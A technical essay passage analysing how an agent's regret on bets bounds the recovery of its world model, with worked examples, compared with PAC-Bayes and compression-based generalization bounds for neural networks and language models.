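The proof starts from the link between an agent's regret on one bet and how often it picks the wrong side. Suppose the better side wins with probability 1/2 + g and the worse side with probability 1/2 − g. If the agent picks the worse side with probability w, its regret is

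w × 4g/(1+2g).

In the courier's bet on more than 6 successes in ten, the better side wins with probability 0.65, so g is 0.15. Always picking the worse side gives the regret of 0.46 found earlier, and picking it a quarter of the time gives 0.12. Low regret therefore rules out frequent wrong choices on lopsided bets but barely limits them on close ones. If g is 0.01, an agent can pick the worse side every time and still have a regret below 0.04 (own calculation).

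To recover the transition probabilities, the outsider offers a bet for every combination of state, action and next state, and for every threshold r from 0 to N. Let δ̄ be the average regret over all these bets. The outsider estimates each transition's probability by adding up the agent's probabilities of declaring "more than r", subtracting 1/2 and dividing by N. A courier with no regret on ten-trial bets declares "more than" at the seven thresholds from 0 to 6, so the estimate is 6.5/10.

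For any γ between 0 and 1/2, the average error of these estimates is at most

2t × (average of √(P(1−P)/N)) + δ̄/c + a term proportional to 1/N,

where c = 4γ/(1+2γ) and t = √((1+2γ)/(1−2γ)).

The number γ separates close bets, where g is below γ, from lopsided ones. Regret can't constrain the agent's choices on the close bets, so the proof assumes they are all wrong. Chebyshev's inequality limits their number, which gives the first term. On average, the agent can put at most δ̄/c of its choices on the lopsided bets on the wrong side. A larger γ reduces the second term but increases the first, and the outsider can choose the γ that gives the smallest total. Nayebi doesn't give the last term explicitly, but the constants in the proof add up to about 3.5/N (own calculation).

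The theorem covers agents that choose at random, and an agent can have a regret of 1 on some bets without making the bound infinite. The number of bets doesn't appear in the formula.

### Knowing more than "it never happens"

Since c is always below 1, the bound is larger than the average regret δ̄. Predicting 0 for every transition has an average error of 1/|S|, or 0.05 for 20 states, so the theorem can improve on that guess only if δ̄ is below 1/|S|.

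Even then, it may need very deep goals. For example, an environment might have 20 states, with each action leading to one of five equally likely next states. With an average regret of 0.04, the bound falls below 0.05 only after about 12,700 trials, or a goal depth of about 25,000 (own calculation).

A better proof would not remove this limit, because some ignorant agents have low average regret. In the same environment, with 50 trials, an agent that always declares "at most r", as though no transition ever happened, has an average regret of 0.041 (own calculation). Most of the bets concern impossible transitions, and it wins all of those. Richens and colleagues used an average regret of 0.04 to measure how deep their agents' goals could go. Their bets were on runs of successes or failures, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a small average regret can show very little about an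 agent's knowledge when most transitions are impossible.

The outsider can avoid much of this problem by averaging only over next states that can occur. Predicting 0 then has an average error of 0.2. If the average regret on the remaining bets is 0.04, the bound falls below 0.2 after about 138 trials, at a depth of 277 (own calculation). But this requires the outsider to already know which transitions are possible, which is part of what a world model contains.

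Nayebi also asks what kind of causal knowledge the recovered model contains. If the transition probabilities describe the effects of actions, the agent must approximately encode those effects. But the probabilities don't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose the elevator and the stairs each work half the time. In one building, they always work or fail together, and in another, exactly one of them works on each occasion. The transition probabilities are identical, so we can't tell the buildings apart even from a perfect courier's choices. Yet after a successful elevator ride, the stairs would also have worked in the first building but not in the second.

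### Bets when part of the world is hidden

Nayebi asks what an agent that can't see everything must be able to predict about future observations. In a fair bet, the agent says whether some event will occur after a given sequence of actions and wins if it is right. Low average regret limits how often the agent chooses wrongly on lopsided bets. If the better side has at least a 0.8 probability of winning on half the bets, an agent with an average regret of 0.04 picks the better side at least 89% of the time on those bets (own calculation). This guarantee is informative because a coin flip would pick the better side only half the time.

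These choices don't reveal the probabilities. Suppose the elevator works either all day or not at all, and the courier can't tell which until trying it. It works on 60% of days in one building and on 90% in another. In both buildings, the courier should bet that it will work. Asking about ten rides instead of one doesn't help, because all ten succeed or fail together. Nayebi proves with an example of this kind that even a perfect agent's answers to every fair bet can fail to identify the probabilities. The earlier bets avoided this problem because the attempts were independent.

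The remedy is to offer the agent a lottery as an alternative. The courier can bet on the elevator or take a ticket that wins with a known probability λ. A perfect courier in the first building prefers the elevator until λ reaches 0.6. The outsider uses K evenly spaced values of λ, and estimates the probability as the fraction of them at which the agent prefers the event. If δ̄ is the average regret over these choices, the mean squared error of the estimates is at most

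2δ̄ + 1/(4K²).

The proof relies on large errors leading to large losses. With 100 lotteries, an estimate off by 0.1 requires about ten wrong choices. Their losses range from about 0.005 for the lottery closest to the true probability to 0.095 for the farthest, so the average loss over all 100 choices is 0.005, or half the square of the error (own calculation).

With an average regret of 0.04 and ten lotteries, the bound on mean squared error is 0.0825. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, always guessing 1/2 gives a mean squared error of 0.0833, so the bound is barely better than guessing. To guarantee a root-mean-square error of at most 0.1, the average regret must be no more than about 0.004 with ten lotteries, or 0.005 with many more (own calculation).

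Some of the looseness comes from the last step of the proof, which bounds the error using the agent's raw loss in winning probability and then replaces that loss with regret, which is never smaller. An agent that assigns every event a probability of 1/2 has an average raw loss of 0.042, and doubling this gives its true mean squared error of 0.083. Its average regret is 0.087, which doubles to 0.173 (own calculation). An agent with a regret of 0.04 therefore knows more than this one, although its error bound of 0.08 is barely below the first agent's true error.

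Nayebi considers the method promising for advanced agents in open-ended settings because it makes no assumptions about how the environment changes over time. A further theorem also assumes that predictions change by fixed linear rules, and recovers those rules. Even with only two basic predictions, two actions and two observations, its conditions require an average regret of at most about 0.006 (own calculation).

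### Memory

The same reasoning shows what an agent has to remember. Suppose a courier sometimes sees an "out of order" notice in the lobby before going upstairs, and later has to bet on the elevator from a spot where the notice isn't visible. If the courier's memory is the same whether or not there was a notice, the bet is also the same, and it must be wrong in one of the two cases. Nayebi derives a minimum regret from this. If 10% of the pairs of situations and bets are like this, and the better side wins with probability at least 0.8 in each situation, the average regret is at least 0.0375 (own calculation). An agent with less regret must remember at least some of these differences.

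Three consequences follow for particular sets of tasks. If the tasks fall into separate groups, the agent must preserve the distinctions that matter within each group. If hidden conditions can reverse the best bet, its memory must track them. Nayebi compares such memory to moods and drives in animals, but makes no claim about consciousness. Finally, if two agents have vanishing regret on the same tasks and remember no more than they need, their memories must be the same up to relabeling.

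The first result becomes vacuous for small groups. Consider a group that makes up 5% of the tasks, with an average regret of 0.04 and the better side winning at least 80% of the time. The upper bound on the probability that the memory confuses situations that call for opposite bets is then 2.1 (own calculation), but a probability can never exceed 1.

### Measuring regret when the best possible score is unknown

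Richens and colleagues argue that assuming an agent is competent is more defensible than assuming it has a world model, because one can measure competence. An experimenter can measure how often an agent succeeds, but calculating its regret also requires the best possible success rate, which is usually unknown.

One substitute for the best possible performance is the best performance anyone has seen, but this makes regret look too small if a better agent is possible. If an agent succeeds 40% of the time, the best known agent 50% and the best possible agent 80%, the apparent regret is 1 − 40/50 = 0.2 and the true regret is 1 − 40/80 = 0.5. The theorems guarantee nothing when the regret put into them is too low.

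The safe substitute for the optimal success rate is 1, since no agent can do better. This gives the agent's failure rate, which is never smaller than its regret but counts bad luck as well as bad choices. On a bet near the switching point, both sides win about half the time, so even a perfect agent has a failure rate of about one half.

For deterministic agents, using the failure rate instead of the regret raises the bound of Richens and colleagues by at most a factor of √2 (own calculation). The better side of a bet wins at least half the time, so an agent with regret δ succeeds at least (1−δ)/2 of the time, and their formula contains 1/√(1−δ).

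The theorem for randomized agents in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* is more fragile because it requires regret below 1/2. The table shows the effect for a perfect agent betting on the courier's elevator, using the largest error over all values of P (own calculation).

| Trials N | Perfect agent's highest failure rate | Deterministic bound, regret known to be 0 | Deterministic bound, using failure rate | Randomized bound, regret known to be 0 | Randomized bound, using failure rate |
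|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.158 | 0.201 | 0.332 | 0.499 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.050 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.143 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.047 |

The last column assumes that the experimenter knows the failure rate exactly. With 100 trials, it takes more than 1,000 plays of a bet to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate of 0.46 is below 1/2. With 1,000 trials, it takes more than 10,000 plays (own calculation). If the elevator worked half the time and N were odd, a perfect agent's failure rate would be exactly 1/2 at one threshold, and no number of plays would give a bound.

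Other kinds of bet give worse results. A perfect courier choosing between ten elevator successes in a row and three failures in a row wins 2.8% of the time, a failure rate of 0.97. With lotteries, a perfect agent wins two-thirds of its bets on average if the true probabilities are spread evenly. Using its failure rate of 1/3 in place of δ̄ gives an upper bound of 0.67 on the mean squared error, eight times the error from always guessing 1/2 (own calculation).

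Averaging the failure rate over bets helps, because only bets with thresholds near the switch are close to even. In 100 trials with the courier's elevator, a perfect agent's failure rate is 0.46 on its worst bet but 0.036 on average. Putting 0.036 into Nayebi's formula gives an error bound of 0.24 for this transition, compared with 0.13 if we knew the regret was zero (own calculation). Both bounds are informative because they are below the baseline of 1/2.

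### How many bets it takes

The failure rate is also an estimate, and the number of plays needed to estimate it depends on whether the theorem needs the worst case or the average. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 102,000 possible bets on 50 trials. Measuring the failure rate on every one to within 0.1, with 95% confidence in all the estimates together, would take about 74 million plays. The proof for deterministic agents uses only the two bets on either side of each switch, which reduces this to about 2.3 million. Estimating the average failure rate to within 0.01 takes only about 15,000 plays of randomly chosen bets, however many bets there are (own calculation).

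That is enough to detect an agent that knows nothing. If five next states are equally likely, a perfect agent loses 1.1% of these random bets, and the agent that always declares "at most" loses 4.9%. But the formula doesn't reflect this difference. Its last term, 3.5/N, is 0.07 for 50 trials, which already exceeds the 0.05 error from predicting 0 everywhere (own calculation).

A more basic objection to measuring regret this way is that scoring a bet requires counting how often the transition happened, and those counts make the bound unnecessary. The 2.3 million plays include over a million attempts at each combination of state and action, enough to estimate every transition probability to within about 0.002. The theorem's bound at this depth is 0.07 even for an agent with no regret (own calculation). The experimenter can instead compare the probabilities recovered from the agent's choices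 directly with the observed frequencies.

The average-regret theorem avoids the objection in environments too large to sample completely. With a million combinations of state and action, 15,000 random plays leave most combinations untested, but the theorem, like a generalization bound, limits the average error over all combinations, tested or not. Suppose each action has five possible next states, which the experimenter knows, with random probabilities that sum to 1. For a perfect agent and bets on 400 trials, the sampled failure rate would guarantee an average error of at most about 0.10 (own calculation), compared with 0.13 if the experimenter assigned each possible state a probability of 0.2.

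This bound is informative, and it comes from a quantity that someone could measure without knowing the environment's probabilities. The bets are difficult in practice because they have a goal depth of 801. In every play, the agent has to return 400 times to the same state, out of perhaps hundreds of thousands.

### Benchmark scores and time horizons

Existing benchmark scores would be much easier to use, but they can't stand in for δ or δ̄ until someone proves that success on tasks like those in a benchmark implies a world model. A model's failure rate on a benchmark's fixed set of tasks is an upper limit on its average regret on those tasks. But the theorems need regret on bets about transitions, and a benchmark of software repairs contains none. Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish internal states that its goals never test. Richens and colleagues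 think that many other sets of simple tasks probably imply a world model, and leave finding them to future work.

METR, which evaluates AI models, publishes a figure that looks closer to what the theorems need because it combines a success rate with task length. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

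The 50% is an average over different tasks, so it does not imply a regret of at most 0.5 at a large goal depth. A model may fail at some of the tasks every time, which would make its largest regret 1. Nayebi's bound is larger than 0.5 when the average failure rate is 0.5, and the theorem for randomized agents stops applying when the worst-case failure rate reaches 0.5.

A task's duration also doesn't determine its goal depth. A mathematician might spend 16 hours proving one difficult lemma, which could count as a single sub-goal, while a clerk entering records could complete hundreds in the same time. For the same model and environment, the deterministic formula with a regret of 0.5 would give an error bound of 0.27 if a 16-hour task had one sub-goal per hour, and 0.03 if it had one per minute (own calculation).

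A more suitable unit of length would not solve this, because depth improves the theorem's accuracy only when it comes from repeated attempts at the same transition. During a long software task, the files, test results and agent's notes keep changing, so the agent may never be in exactly the same state twice. Completing the task shows that the agent can handle a long sequence of different steps, but it may not involve the repetition the theorem needs.

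## Priors learned from data

In Dziugaite and Roy's 2017 experiment, the KL divergence between posterior and prior made up more than 99% of the complexity term in the 16.1% bound (own calculation). The divergence is small only if the prior gives reasonable probability to the networks that training produces, and a prior chosen without using the data rarely does.

If a share p of the prior's probability falls on networks that do the task well, and the posterior is the prior restricted to those networks, the KL divergence is ln(1/p). A divergence of 5,144, as in 2017, corresponds to a share of about 1 in 10^2,234 (own calculation). Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) prove in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* that for most PAC-Bayes bounds the best obtainable guarantee depends only on the distribution of training error under the prior. A tight bound therefore needs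 a prior that already favors good networks.

The prior must be independent of the examples used to compute the bound, but it may depend on other examples. It may also depend on the distribution the examples come from, if enough is known about that distribution.

### Training the prior on part of the data

The simplest remedy is to train a network on some of the examples, center the prior on its weights, and compute the bound on the remaining examples. This brings the prior closer to the posterior but leaves fewer examples for the bound. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) works out when this gives a tighter bound.

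For some PAC-Bayes bounds, the best prior that uses no training data is the average of the posteriors that the training procedure would produce from all possible training sets. With this prior, the average KL divergence between posterior and prior equals the mutual information between the trained weights and the training examples, which measures how much knowing one would reveal about the other. Computing this prior requires knowing the data distribution, and even this prior can give a vacuous bound.

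Their example is a simple classifier trained on 100 examples. A few coordinates of each example carry the label and the rest are noise. Training goes through the examples once and adds each to the weights, with a step size of 1 for the first, 1/2 for the second and 1/100 for the last. The noise in the early examples therefore has a lasting effect on the weights, which a prior can't reflect unless it is based on those examples. The first 24 examples contribute 98% of the variance of the noise in the weights (own calculation). The bound is above 1 with the best data-independent prior, and about 0.15 when the prior is based on the first 24 examples and the bound is computed on the other 76.

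Real networks behave similarly. Dziugaite and colleagues trained a network on all the data, then trained another from the same starting weights on only the first part of the data, in the same order. The more data the second network was trained on, the closer its weights came to those of the first. To approximate the best possible prior, they also tried replacing the missing data with fresh examples from the same source. Once the prior was trained on about 40% of the original data, the fresh examples brought it no closer to the first network's weights.

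For networks trained in the ordinary way and then randomized slightly, a prior learned from data gave an error bound on MNIST of about 11% at best, compared with 46% for the best bound published before. Training the original network longer loosened the bound, apparently because the extra training moved the weights in ways the prior could not predict.

Training the posterior to minimize the bound gave much tighter bounds. For a network of 838,000 weights classifying the ten digits, a prior centered on random weights gave a bound of 30.3% and a test error of 11.6%. When 70% of the data was used to learn the prior, the bound fell to 3.1% and the test error to 2.2%. On CIFAR-10, the bound was about 23% and the test error about 20%, while ordinary training of the same network design gave a test error of 16%.

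Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found almost the same improvement for the same fully connected design, from 31.6% to 2.8%. They trained the prior's center on half the images, using dropout (randomly switching off units during training) because the prior overfitted easily. They then started the posterior at the prior and trained it on all the images. For their convolutional network on the digits, the KL divergence fell from about 6,200 to under 10 (own calculation).

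On CIFAR-10, learning the prior from 70% of the images instead of half lowered the 15-layer network's bound from 19.5% to 16.7%. *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2021) compared different shares on six data sets and concluded that the best share may differ between data sets. The paper also reports promising results from setting aside a little of the prior's data to check the prior itself.

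### Priors that hardly depend on any single example

A prior can also use all the data if it depends very little on each example. Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, made this precise with a concept from data protection. A randomized procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. If such a procedure chooses the prior P, the PAC-Bayes inequality still holds with a slightly larger right-hand side:

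( KL(Q‖P) + ln(4√m/α) ) / m + ε²/2 + ε√( ln(4/α) / 2m ).

For 60,000 examples and α = 0.05, setting ε = 0.1 adds 0.0056, the same as raising the KL divergence by about 340. Setting ε = 1 adds 0.51, which would allow a test error of 40% even for a network with no training errors and zero KL divergence (own calculation). So ε has to be well below 1, which limits how much the prior can learn.

One way to get a private prior is to pick weights at random, with a probability that falls exponentially with their training loss. A parameter τ sets how strongly the choice favors low loss, and ε is proportional to τ/m. Nobody can sample exactly from this distribution for a neural network. Dziugaite and Roy used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise, and proved that their bound still holds if the result is close enough to a private one. They could not measure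 how close it was, so they compared the bound with the test error, which never exceeded it. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues point out that the method had no guarantee for a finite amount of training.

The comparison was with an earlier bound by Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor, which replaces the KL divergence with a formula that depends on τ but not on the data. The bound has to hold for every data set, including one with random labels, so it must become vacuous once τ is large enough for a network to memorize random labels, even if the network does well on real ones. The table gives MNIST results for a network whose prior was trained with τ = 1,000 and whose posterior was trained with a larger τ.

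| τ for the posterior | Test error | Bound with the private prior | Bound of Lever and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 12% | 21% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 7% | 35% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 6% | 65% | 100% |

The private prior keeps the bound informative for longer, but the bound still loosens as the network improves. On a synthetic data set of 50 examples, where the KL divergence was easier to estimate, the private bound stayed informative at values of τ that would let the network memorize random labels. Later work has mostly split the data instead, which is simpler and has given far tighter bounds.

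### Weights that differ without changing the network

Some of the KL divergence has nothing to do with the data. If a network's units output zero for negative inputs and pass on the rest, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. But if the prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, an incoming and an outgoing weight of 2 together add 4 to the KL divergence because of their distance from the prior's mean. Rescaled to 20 and 0.2, they add about 200 (own calculation).

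In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025) look for the rescaling that makes the divergence smallest. The PAC-Bayes inequality holds for every posterior at once, so the search adds no penalty to the bound. For a prior centered on zero, there is a single best rescaling, and their algorithm reaches it by adjusting one unit at a time.

The experiments used MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights and a CIFAR-10 network with about 5.2 million. The KL divergence typically fell to about a quarter of its original value and the bound to about half, as expected for a bound that grows with the square root of the divergence. Some bounds fell from above 1 to below 1. A divergence computed in a space where rescaled copies of a network coincide is provably never larger than the one obtained by rescaling, but nobody knows how to compute it for networks of practical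 size.

The world-model theorem needs no such correction. Its bound depends only on the agent's choices, so two networks that always make the same choices get the same bound (own reasoning).

### The hold-out objection

If the prior was trained on 70% of the data, its center is already a good network, and the other 30% can serve as an ordinary test set. A tight bound tends to need a prior with low variance, which keeps the posterior close to the prior. Picard-Weibel and colleagues observe that bounds with learned priors are usually close to what the simpler procedure of testing the prior's center on the held-out data would give. They describe the learned-prior approach as "an unduly complex way to get test bounds" and add that the results are not the tightest test bounds.

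The results of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues support them. The last column of the table gives the bound that the prior's center would get from the images not used to train it, assuming its error rate on them equals its test error rate (own calculation).

| Data | Share used for the prior | PAC-Bayes bound | Test error of the prior's center | Hold-out bound for the prior's center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
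| Digits, ten classes | 50% | 1.55% | 1.04% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70% | 16.7% | 14.9% | 15.7% |

The hold-out bound is lower in both cases, and it applies to an ordinary network instead of a randomized one. The true difference may be larger, because the 16.7% seems to come from dividing by all 50,000 training images, although all but 15,000 of them were used to learn the prior. Dividing by 15,000 would give 17% or 18% (own calculation).

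The posterior had also improved very little on the prior. The randomized digit network had the same test error as the prior's center, 1.04%. A nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 did reduce test error, from 25.2% to 23.1%, but its bound was 37.3%. Another training objective kept the posterior near the prior and gave a bound of 29.0%, with no improvement in test error.

Dziugaite and colleagues reply that a hold-out bound requires keeping some examples out of training, whereas the PAC-Bayes posterior learns from all of them. They concede that someone who only wants the tightest guarantee should train on most of the data and keep back a small test set. But they wanted to understand why training generalizes, and they argue that a hold-out bound can only show that it does.

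Another reply is that data can be scarce. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) compares PAC-Bayes bounds that use the full training set with hold-out bounds that set aside 0.1% to 50% of it, for language model judges on four benchmarks. When the held-out share was small, PAC-Bayes was tighter on all four, by up to 0.27. The hold-out bound became tighter at a share of about 10% on two benchmarks and 1% on a third, and on the fourth the two bounds stayed within 0.03 of each other. So PAC-Bayes is most useful when a good test set would use up much of a small data set.

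A PAC-Bayes bound can be much lower than the prior's own average error. Picard-Weibel and colleagues give an example with 500 training examples and two candidate models, one that makes no errors on them and one that is wrong half the time. A prior that gives each a probability of 1/2 has an average error of 25%, but the best posterior gets a bound of 6.2%. A prior that puts all its probability on a third model with an error of 10% gets a bound of 15.5%. A prior spread over several models can therefore give a better bound than one concentrated on a single decent model, as long as one of the several is good.

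All the data can also serve both purposes. *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) describes a method by Zantedeschi and colleagues that splits the data in two and learns a set of classifiers from each part. The bound covers a mixture of the two sets, with each set evaluated on the part it did not learn from.

### Choosing the bets before measuring them

An experimenter applying the world-model theorem can split the evaluation budget in the same way (own reasoning). They can use the first part to find each transition's switching point by binary search, and the second to measure how often the agent loses the two bets on either side of it. The proof for deterministic agents needs only those two bets.

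Even if the agent's declarations are inconsistent, the search ends at two neighboring thresholds, with the agent declaring "more than" at the first and "at most" at the second, which is enough for the proof. Playing only those two bets cut the earlier estimate for 50 trials, 20 states and 5 actions from 74 million plays to 2.3 million.

This resembles a learned prior, but most of the saving comes from not playing 98,000 irrelevant bets. Choosing the bets after seeing the results would require a guarantee that covers all 102,000 bets at once, which takes 726 plays per bet instead of 565 (own calculation). Each transition has only 51 possible thresholds, and ln 51 is 3.9, whereas the KL divergence that a learned prior removes from a neural network's bound is in the thousands.

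Choosing the goal depth also requires few extra plays. With known regrets it requires none, as for the courier who thinks the elevator works 65% of the time. With measured failure rates, picking the best of five depths afterwards adds ln 5, or 1.6, to the logarithm, which means about 14% more plays (own calculation). Using a small trial run to choose the depth could avoid this increase.

### Watching the environment first

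The experimenter could instead use part of the budget to observe the environment directly. Nayebi's bound on the average error improves greatly if the outsider knows which transitions are possible. Suppose each action leads to one of five equally likely next states. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, trying every action 42 times in every state, or 4,200 tries in total, reveals all 500 possible transitions with at least 95% probability (own calculation). A next state that never appeared could still have a probability of up to 0.22, so the list of possible transitions is reliable only if rare ones don't matter.

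But the experimenter can also estimate the probabilities from these tries. After k tries, the standard error of an estimated probability is √(P(1−P)/k). The world-model theorem's bound is √(P(1−P)/(N(1−δ))), the same expression with N(1−δ) in place of k. An agent that can handle bets on N trials therefore gives about as much information as N(1−δ) direct observations of each transition. After 42 tries, an agent with a regret δ of up to 0.2 would have to handle 53 trials, at a goal depth of 107, before its bound improved on the experimenter's own estimates (own calculation).

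The exact calculation is more favorable to the agent. With 25 trials and a regret of at most 0.04, it gave a range for P with a half-width of 0.022, which equals the standard error after about 520 tries. If we know only that the regret is at most 0.5, the half-width is 0.06, which equals the standard error after about 70 tries (own calculation). So we can learn more about P from a competent agent than from a modest number of direct observations, especially if we can establish that its regret is very low.

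Observing the environment also lowers the trivial baseline, because an experimenter with 42 tries can guess with error well below 1/2 without looking at the agent. An error bound of 0.1 would then add almost no information, though it would be informative without those observations.

### How much an optimal policy reveals

Harwood and colleagues (2026) measure how much an agent's behavior reveals about its environment without using diagnostic goals. Their agent fully observes the environment and aims to maximize a reward that depends on the state. It follows a fixed rule that gives one action for each state. An outside observer starts with a uniform prior over environments, meaning that all sets of transition probabilities are equally likely, and then learns which rule is optimal. For any reward that isn't the same in every state, this provides |S| log₂|A| bits of information about the environment,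 where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions.

There are |A|^|S| rules that assign one action to each state. Relabeling the actions in a state leaves the uniform prior unchanged, so each rule is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning the optimal rule narrows the possible environments to one of these shares.

The courier's building has two states and two actions, so the optimal rule carries two bits. Suppose the reward is for being on the third floor. On the ground floor, the optimal courier takes whichever of the elevator and stairs is more likely to work. When the outsider sees the courier take the elevator, they learn that it is more reliable than the stairs, which rules out half of the possible pairs of probabilities. Their best guess for the elevator rises from 0.5 to 0.71, but the guess's average error falls only from 0.25 to 0.20, because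 the elevator could still have almost any reliability (own calculation).

With 20 states and 5 actions, the optimal rule carries about 46 bits. The environment has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 free transition probabilities, so the rule carries about 0.024 bits per probability. If the information were spread evenly, it would narrow the range of each probability by less than 2%. Halving every range would take 1,900 bits, which would require the optimal rules for at least 41 different rewards (own calculation).

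A single rule can provide at most about 46 bits, whatever the proof, because it is a choice among 5²⁰ rules. Richens and colleagues get much more by asking many more questions. With 50 trials, each switch can be at any of 51 thresholds, so each transition provides up to 5.7 bits, and 1,900 transitions provide at most about 10,800 bits (own calculation). An agent therefore needs a detailed world model to win every bet, but may need very little of one to be optimal for a single reward.

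### An informed prior over environments

The outsider could replace the uniform prior with one learned from observed transitions, as Dziugaite and colleagues replaced a prior chosen without data with a learned one. The mutual information between a neural network's weights and its data adds to the bound, so a prior that reduces it helps, whereas the mutual information between an agent's policy and its environment is what the outsider gains by watching.

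An informed prior can only reduce that gain (own reasoning). The environment determines the optimal rule, apart from ties, so the information gained equals the outsider's uncertainty about the rule, which is greatest under the uniform prior. Suppose observation lets the outsider name the best action in each state with 90% confidence, with the other 10% spread evenly over the remaining four actions. If the states are independent, watching the agent then provides about 13 bits instead of 46 (own calculation).

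The outsider still ends up with a more accurate model of the environment by also using the earlier observations. But those observations are evidence about the environment, not the agent, so someone who wants to show that the agent has learned a model can credit the agent with only the remaining 13 bits.

An informed prior can also reduce the information needed to identify the environment. If the outsider knows that the environment is one of 1,000 candidates, such as the settings of a known simulator, identifying the right one takes only 10 bits. The optimal rule can carry up to 46 bits, so it could be enough to identify the environment exactly, provided that no two candidates have the same optimal rule. Unrelated candidates would almost certainly have different optimal rules, but similar ones would often share one. For example, the courier takes the elevator whether it works 65% or 70% of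 the time.

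## Compression and the model that the bound is about

Learning the prior moves it closer to the trained network, so the network takes fewer bits to describe. Compression instead replaces the network with one that has a shorter description. This lowers K, the description length in the code-length bound, but the guarantee then applies to the compressed network, not the original.

### Shortening a network's description

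Pruning sets a network's least important weights to zero, and quantizing rounds the rest to a few allowed values. A coding scheme then gives common values short codes and rare values long ones. Suppose 90% of the weights end up as 0 and the others are evenly divided between +1 and −1. A fixed-length code needs 2 bits per weight, while arithmetic coding, which can use a fraction of a bit per symbol, needs about 0.57 on average (own calculation). A million weights would still take about 570,000 bits, but the bound for 60,000 images in two classes was informative only if the network took at most 43,000.

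Training in a random subspace saves much more. A program generates random starting weights θ₀ and a random matrix P from a short seed. The network's weights are θ₀ + Pw, and training adjusts only w, a short list of numbers. The seed and w are enough to rebuild the network, so K is little more than the number of bits in w. If w has 5,000 entries of 2 bits each, the bound for 60,000 images is the training error plus 0.24 (own calculation). A shorter w lowers K but makes the data harder to fit, so researchers try several lengths and keep the one with the lowest bound.

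In 2018, Zhou and colleagues combined compression with PAC-Bayes in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*. ImageNet contains more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Their guarantee, like Dziugaite and Roy's, was for a randomized network. In 2022, Lotfi, Finzi and others developed the subspace method for image networks and learned the rounding levels during training. A year later, Lotfi and colleagues described compression bounds as the tightest available for modern image networks on large data sets.

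### The first bounds for language models

Nonvacuous bounds were harder to get for language models because these models have far more weights and because their usual measure of error, bits per token, has no upper limit. Bits per token is the average of −log₂ of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Guessing evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives 15.6 bits per token. The error is infinite if the model gives a correct token a probability of zero, but Hoeffding's inequality requires a bounded error.

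Lotfi and colleagues capped the loss on each token by mixing the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing. If the share is a tenth, no token can have a loss above 18.9 bits (own calculation). The generalization bound then applies to the smoothed model, and its penalty for description length grows in proportion to the range of possible losses.

To shorten the description, they trained GPT-2 models from scratch in a random subspace combined with low-rank adaptation, which writes the change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. At rank 4, the thin matrices for a 768 by 768 weight matrix have 6,144 entries in total, instead of 589,824 (own calculation). The random subspace reduces these entries to a shorter list of numbers, which they quantized and coded.

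For the version with 124 million weights, the bound was 12.12 bits per token. The bound on next-token error was 96.4%, which is barely informative because random guessing is wrong 99.99% of the time. The same network trained normally had a vacuous bound of 70.76 bits per token. Shuffling the tokens within each sequence loosened the bounds and made the one on next-token error vacuous, so the original bounds depended partly on word order.

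Lotfi and colleagues conclude that larger models compress and generalize better, but the evidence is thin. Four larger models, with up to 849 million weights, had bounds of 11.95 to 12.10 bits, slightly better than the smaller model's 12.12. But two of the four had worse bounds on next-token error, and all four had worse bounds on how often the right token is missing from the model's top 100. Lotfi and colleagues tuned the larger models less, which may have made their bounds worse.

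### From documents to tokens

The code-length bound requires independent examples, but the tokens in a document depend on one another, so the 2023 bounds counted each document as one example. The training text had over 9 billion tokens, or 9 million documents if a document averages 1,000 tokens. To keep the penalty on the error rate at 0.5, the model's description can have at most 6.5 million bits, or 0.05 bits for each of the 124 million weights. Counting each token as an example would allow 52 bits per weight (own calculation), more than enough to store the original network.

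*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang et al., 2024) counts each token as a data point. At each position, it compares the model's loss on the actual token with the expected loss given the preceding text. The difference averages zero for any preceding text, so dependence between tokens doesn't bias the sum of the differences. Azuma's inequality then limits this sum just as Hoeffding's inequality does for independent examples. The formula stays the same, with m as the number of tokens.

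The table compares the results. Meta's LLaMA2 models have 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, quantized to 2 bits each. Their bounds use the Amber data set, which has 1.2 trillion tokens.

| Model | Compression | Unit counted | Bound, bits per token | Bound, next-token error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | Random subspace, low rank | Documents | 12.12 | 96.4% |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | Random subspace, low rank | Tokens | 10.49 | 90.4% |
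| GPT-2, 124 million weights | Quantized after normal training | Tokens | 7.61 | 74.8% |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | Quantized after normal training | Tokens | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | Quantized after normal training | Tokens | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | Quantized after normal training | Tokens | 6.39 | 58.3% |
| Random guess | – | – | 15.0 to 15.6 | 99.99% |

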